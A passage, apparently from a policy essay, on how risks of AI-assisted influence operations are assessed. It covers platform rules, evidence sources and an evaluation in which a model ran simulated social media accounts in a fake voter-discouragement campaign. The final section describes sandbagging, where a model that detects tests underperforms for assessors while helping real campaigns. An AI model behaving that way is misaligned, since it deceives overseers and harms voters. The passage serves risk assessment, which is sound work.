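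A model could also meet Google's threshold for manipulation without understanding what it was doing to anyone. Google lists "scientific understanding" among the general abilities that its risk assessments will have to evaluate, but because the term appears alongside tool use and reasoning, it most likely means the ability to do scientific work.

### Measuring spread

A developer can't know before release how far people will spread a model's output. The European Union's Digital Services Act makes the companies that run large online platforms responsible for part of the work of finding out. They must assess each year how their services could contribute to information manipulation and coordinated fake accounts, and give approved researchers access to their data. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* notes that the United States has no comparable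 law and even the European rules don't cover the whole problem.

The evidence for a full assessment is therefore scattered:

| Part of the risk | Useful evidence | Who is most likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Who wants to misuse the model | Account activity, leaks, investigations | AI companies, governments, journalists |
| Compliance | Repeated and reworded requests | Developers, outside testers |
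| Usable share | Drafts judged by an operator's standards, in the languages the operator needs | Developers, outside testers |
| Spread | Views, shares and links between accounts | Platforms |
| Effect on readers | Randomised experiments | Researchers |
| Uplift | The same task with and without the model | Almost nobody |

Some tests try to cover several parts at once. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* describes an evaluation in which Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview tools for running accounts on simulated social media platforms, where it faced moderation and opposition from other accounts. One scenario was a fake grassroots campaign to discourage voting. A model could write excellent posts and still fail this test if the platform removed its accounts. But the platform and its users were simulated, so the test couldn't show how many real voters would have stayed at home.

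### When the model can tell it is being tested

Any score for a model's output also assumes that the model will behave similarly outside the test. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. OpenAI lists "sandbagging", performing differently in a safety test than in real conditions, as a subject for further research. If OpenAI finds sandbagging, it will either use a testing method that overcomes it or assume the worst plausible result.

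A model's comprehension matters to the assessor even if it makes no difference to readers. A model that can tell a test from a real request might write clumsy reports for the assessor and convincing ones for a campaign worker, so the assessor would underestimate the risk. A model that can't tell the difference can't deliberately underperform on tests in this way, which is called sandbagging. Even without sandbagging, a test can underestimate the risk because users may later find better prompts and tools than the testers had, so OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound.
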